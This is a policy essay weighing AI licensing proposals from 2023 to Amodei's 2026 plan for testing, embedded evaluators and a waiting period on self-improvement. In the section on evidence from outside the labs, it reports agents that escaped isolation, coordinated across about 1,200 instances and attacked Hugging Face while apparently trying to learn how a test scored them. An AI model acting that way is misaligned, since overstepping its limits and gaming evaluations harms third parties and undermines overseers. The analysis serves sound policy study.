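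### The licensing proposal of 2023

Altman's remarks to the Senate were too vague to test, because he hadn't settled what a license would cover. Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so a reader who judged only by motive would dismiss the paper.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that the most capable general-purpose models might acquire abilities that threaten public safety, and that this would be hard to regulate for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release. Developers can't reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Models also spread quickly once somebody publishes, steals or copies them. The group therefore wanted safety standards, a duty to register and report on frontier models, and a regulator with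 power to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses. They listed regulatory capture and the centralization of power among the risks of their own proposal.

Outside evidence of the danger was thin at the time. In June 2023 researchers at MIT reported that students without scientific training had used chatbots for an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on acquiring them. But the exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots. A RAND Corporation study published in January 2024 did have one, and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. The outside group now called METR tested GPT-4's autonomy for OpenAI and found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

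These results were a good reason not to license the models of 2023, but Altman hadn't proposed doing that. They couldn't show whether future models would need licenses. Anderljung and colleagues argued for precaution because a government that waits until a model proves dangerous may find that thousands of people already have a copy. That is a strong reason to give officials the staff and information to recognize a dangerous model, but a weaker reason to require permits before anyone has seen one.

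Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licenses wouldn't reduce the danger. In their view, governments can't keep capable models away from bad actors for long, because the knowledge is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They preferred to protect the likely targets of an attack, for instance by improving the filters that catch fraudulent email. They also worried that licensing would concentrate the market, leaving everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses.

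Suppose a dangerous model costs $100 million to train today, and the cost of matching it halves every year. After five years, a group with about $3 million could build one without anyone's permission. Licensing would then delay the danger rather than prevent it. The delay would still be valuable if governments used it to build the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues compared disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They found that proposals often don't match the harm they are supposed to address, and that a law outside AI policy may address it better. For example, a regulator who wants to stop people from making pathogens might do more by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also doubted that governments had the technical methods and staff to carry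 out many of the proposals. A licensing agency has to decide whether a model is safe enough, and in 2023 there was no agreed way to measure that.

The burden on small developers depended on the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 computing operations as a simple way to define which models to cover. If 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, 10^26 would cost about $140 million, so almost no start-up would have needed a license at first.

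A license can hinder entrants in a less obvious way, because an agency can block them by failing to act. If an overworked agency doesn't answer an application, the applicant can't proceed, while the incumbent keeps selling its approved model. Under a duty to register, a company that hears nothing can go ahead. On the evidence available in 2023, registration, incident reports and government testing were easier to justify than a license, because they would have given officials much of the information they lacked with less harm to entrants.

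### Amodei's proposals of September and November 2026

By June 2026, Amodei wanted more than disclosure. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted fines based on a company's global annual revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations.

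In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then proposed three steps. Frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He thought they could now learn so much from existing models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

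In November Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Hot Air and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarize them in similar terms:

- Risk assessments. Companies would assess a frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, not only when they release it. They would disclose serious incidents publicly but could reserve sensitive details for evaluators or regulators.
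- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if it judged the risk unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, much as banks admit government supervisors.
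- A speed limit. For an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety research would probably be exempt.
- Pacing. An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safety measures required at each. It could block a model that crossed a threshold without them, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

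For the last of these, Amodei suggested CAISI, the AI safety body at the federal standards agency NIST. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the combination of testing and pacing "something close to a license to train". The central idea of 2023 had therefore returned, with more detail about what the government would look for and when.

### Evidence from outside the labs

The evidence of danger was much stronger by 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had warned in 2023 that licenses would concentrate power, so it's hard to dismiss the first report as an attempt to bring about licensing.

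An investigation METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. METR's alleged ties to Anthropic are a reason to check its work, but not to doubt that the attack happened, since the victim and OpenAI both reported it.

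The investigation supports Amodei's account of what the agents did, but not his forecast of what a later swarm could do. In the September essay he worried that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He acknowledged that nobody was hurt in July and that the economic damage was minimal.

The proposed speed limit is meant to guard against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. METR attributed the recent near-doubling of Anthropic's pace largely to the company's use of its own AI. This is useful evidence, but according to Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, Anthropic withheld much of the underlying material for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the finding.

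Some support comes from people who would dislike Amodei's law. Hot Air reports that the Chinese government, in its own AI safety framework, warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Its foreign ministry spokesman had complained of "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's September essay. The government has no interest in helping Anthropic obtain an American law, so its warning is unlikely to be part of Anthropic's campaign. In September Google's Logan Kilpatrick also spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He works for a lab, but he was describing progress rather than asking for a rule.

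None of this shows that AI will soon escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by a panel that Yoshua Bengio chaired and 30 countries helped to nominate, found that experts broadly agreed that AI systems at the time couldn't do so, but disagreed widely about the following years. The July 2026 attack, on a company that OpenAI's agents were never asked to attack, makes the worry more concrete, though OpenAI contained the agents. Someone who doubts Amodei's forecast can still think the attack is a good reason for compulsory incident reports and outside inspection.

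### What the waiting period would do

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each new model could design its successor almost instantly, and that each successor had to come from the newest model. Without a wait, there would be no obvious limit on the number of generations in a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four, and a 60-day wait about six. The 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself would allow 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he thinks even a short wait is useful because it stops a new model from starting work on the next one immediately.

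The wait has a smaller effect while people still do much of the work. If a lab needs 180 days to build a successor, it can keep using its previous model during the wait and may lose only a few weeks. The rule would therefore slow labs only a little if Amodei is wrong about the speed of self-improvement, and substantially if he's right. This is an advantage over a fixed cap on the number of models, which would restrict labs equally in both cases.

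However, a lab could evade this wording by building a series of slightly better models, none "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe ordinary research as safety work, since techniques that make a model more reliable often make it more useful too. An embedded evaluator could notice either tactic, which is one reason the principles are more convincing together than separately.

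But the evaluators may see less than "employee-like access" suggests. Thezvi writes that the labs' promises haven't fully held up in practice, because the labs also have trade secrets to protect. He has doubts about risk assessments too. He can't see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game, and he asks who would decide whether a report is good enough. He also relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the safety framework Anthropic wrote for California's SB 53 contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei's first principle would cover internal use, but it would amount to paperwork unless a regulator could reject weak assessments.

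China is the most serious problem for the speed limit. Hot Air points out that the law would bind only American labs, and that 33 researchers from ByteDance and Chinese universities and laboratories posted a five-stage road map to recursive self-improvement two days before Amodei's September essay. Amodei says the American lead is sometimes 6 to 12 months. In the worst case, each generation would lose the full 90 days, and two generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centers. If those measures fail, the waiting period could slow the more closely supervised labs but not the most dangerous research.

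### Costs, exemptions and open models

Amodei says the law should apply only to frontier companies. But a well-funded start-up could reach the threshold of 10^25 operations that Sacks attacked, so a bill might cover start-ups too unless it also includes the revenue and research-spending limits in Anthropic's June framework.

OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes Sacks on a further problem. He said that a company that fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations (trained it a little further for a particular task) would "presumably" inherit all the duties of the law. Legislators could prevent this by counting only the computation that each company adds. Fine-tuning that took 10^22 operations would be 0.1% of the threshold. But a small amount of fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, so a law might still need to forbid removing them specifically.

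Only some of the costs would grow with a company's size. A fine of 1% of revenue would cost an incumbent with $20 billion in revenue $200 million, and an entrant with $40 million in revenue $400,000. But if both had to pay for six embedded evaluators at $400,000 each, the bill would be $2.4 million for either company, which is 6% of the entrant's revenue and about 0.01% of the incumbent's. The revenue and spending limits therefore matter even more for the evaluators than for the fines.

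The principles would also affect open-weight models differently from closed ones. A lab that sells access to a model on its own servers can let customers use the model while keeping it out of its own research, but a developer that publishes the weights can't stop anyone from using them to build a better model the next day. To respect the waiting period, the developer would probably have to delay publication by 60 to 90 days. That's far from the ban LeCun feared, but it would give closed labs two or three months alone in the market with each new generation. A legislature that wanted to protect open models could apply this rule only to the few at the frontier, but those models would pose the greatest danger.

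### Who would hold the power to block?

Under the November principles, Congress would choose an agency to run the system, and the agency would test models itself or license others to do so. This improves on the voluntary arrangement, in which Anthropic chose METR. But Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure. Freedom Bunker relays his complaint that Amodei spends pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who could switch it off.

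That is unfair to Amodei, who, according to InfoCom, asked in June for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he asked for a defined administrative process, which Parekh says was meant to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. Le Pogam still has a point about breadth. In June Amodei limited blocking to four named dangers, but the November list ends with other national security risks, a phrase officials could interpret very broadly.

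Arbitrary decisions are a real danger. In *AI #173*, thezvi describes how the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on a Friday evening in June 2026. Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to thezvi, the method amounted to asking the model to fix insecure code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could easily find the same weaknesses. If he's right, officials shut down a product over an ability that at least one competitor's model also had.

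The following month Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, said Donald Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime. Krishnan had warned of an agency that required "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Thezvi objected in *AI #176 Part 2* that the administration was already deciding case by case which models could go ahead, without published standards. A start-up might need even better connections when no written procedure exists. Anthropic could fly its staff to Washington to negotiate, while a company with ten employees might not get a meeting.

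The United States therefore no longer has the unregulated market that some people compare with Amodei's plan. A written power with deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal could be safer for entrants than an unwritten one, but it would be more dangerous than no power if officials misused it.

### Alternatives and omissions

OpenAI's Altman and Brockman offered an alternative on the day of Amodei's second essay. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which the industry would raise only as companies proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or enforcement. A voluntary scheme creates no legal barrier for start-ups, but it can't restrain a company that ignores it.

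A law could also adopt part of Amodei's plan. It could require risk assessments, incident reports and embedded evaluators, so that the government would know what the labs were doing without having to approve each model. Such a law would hinder new companies less than a power to block training would, but it would be inadequate if evaluators found something dangerous and the company carried on anyway. To cover that case, Congress could let an agency block models from the very largest developers only, and limit that power to the four dangers Amodei named in June.

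Amodei suggested limiting the computation used for research in September, but he now prefers limits on capability. Parekh explains that capability thresholds reward a lab for making its models safer, since better safeguards would let it proceed. They may also be fairer to an efficient newcomer, which wouldn't have to justify its use of chips. But regulators can count computing operations much more easily than they can measure whether a model can escape control. A lab that helps design the test could also make it easier for its own models to pass.

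The November plan would keep existing liability, and Amodei says that compliance with the new law shouldn't protect companies in court. Thezvi strongly agrees. The largest gap is in the thresholds. Diario TI observes that the essay gives no concrete values for the level of capability at which the government could step in. If the threshold is high, the plan might do nothing for years, and if it is low, the plan might cover every ambitious developer. Legislators can't tell whether the plan would entrench incumbents until someone sets those values.

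### What happens after a rule passes

All these judgments concern a rule as its sponsors describe it, but the rule companies eventually have to obey may be very different. Lobbyists can get an exemption removed in a late amendment. An agency can define "significantly more capable" in a way that suits the companies advising it. Public attention fades after a law passes, while the regulated companies continue to follow every detail. So someone who judged a proposal carefully on its merits could still end up supporting a captured law.

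Anthropic's conduct gives this objection some force. Its draft bill of October 2026 was much weaker than the proposals in its chief executive's essays. Any federal law would also be a compromise, because Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills.

A rule's effect can change even if nobody edits it. If the price of computation falls by 30% a year, a training run of 10^26 operations that costs $140 million today will cost about $24 million in five years. A threshold written for the largest labs would then cover start-ups too. Sacks made this criticism of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Union adopted when far fewer models reached it.

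The objection is a reason to write safeguards into the law at the start, not to avoid legislating. Companies can also weaken a law after it passes, by lobbying for waivers or a smaller enforcement budget, and they can influence informal decisions even more easily.

The contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book studied safeguards of this kind in other industries:

- Nolan McCarty concludes that agencies depend most on an industry when its business is complex, which makes independent expertise especially valuable. For AI, this means paying for government staff who can test models without a lab's help.
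- James Kwak shows how financial regulators came to share bankers' assumptions without any bribery. One remedy he discusses is to appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the view that the agency and the industry share.
- Daniel Schwarcz examines programs that represent consumers before insurance regulators. An AI agency could fund similar advocates for the public, and another for small and open-weight developers, who would want opposite things on some questions.
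- Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz want the White House office that reviews new regulations to examine failures to regulate as well. That would help against companies that weaken rules by delaying them.

Carpenter and Moss's contributors were writing about established agencies, and a White House review would be a poor safeguard if the White House itself favored certain companies. Letting states go further than federal law, as Amodei wants, would offer some protection against that, because a company would have to influence many governments instead of one. But a small developer would also have to follow many sets of rules, unless the states adopted similar exemptions.

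Wei and colleagues also propose disclosure of lobbyists' meetings and stricter reviews of officials who move between industry and government. Neither measure would change who pays the evaluators, and there is good experimental evidence that this matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

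Under a similar system for AI, each frontier lab would pay a fee based on its revenue, and an agency would assign the evaluators. Judging whether a model is safe is harder than measuring smoke, and far fewer people are qualified to do it, so random assignment might not be practical. But the agency could rotate evaluators between labs and have a second team repeat some of their tests. These provisions would protect the public from a selfish lab while burdening an honest one very little.

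Congress could deal with drifting thresholds by requiring the agency to review them every two years and publish its reasons, and by letting the power to block models expire unless renewed. But an expiry date would give companies that dislike a good law a regular chance to end it. Congress could reduce that risk by letting only the blocking power expire and keeping the duties to report incidents and admit evaluators in force.
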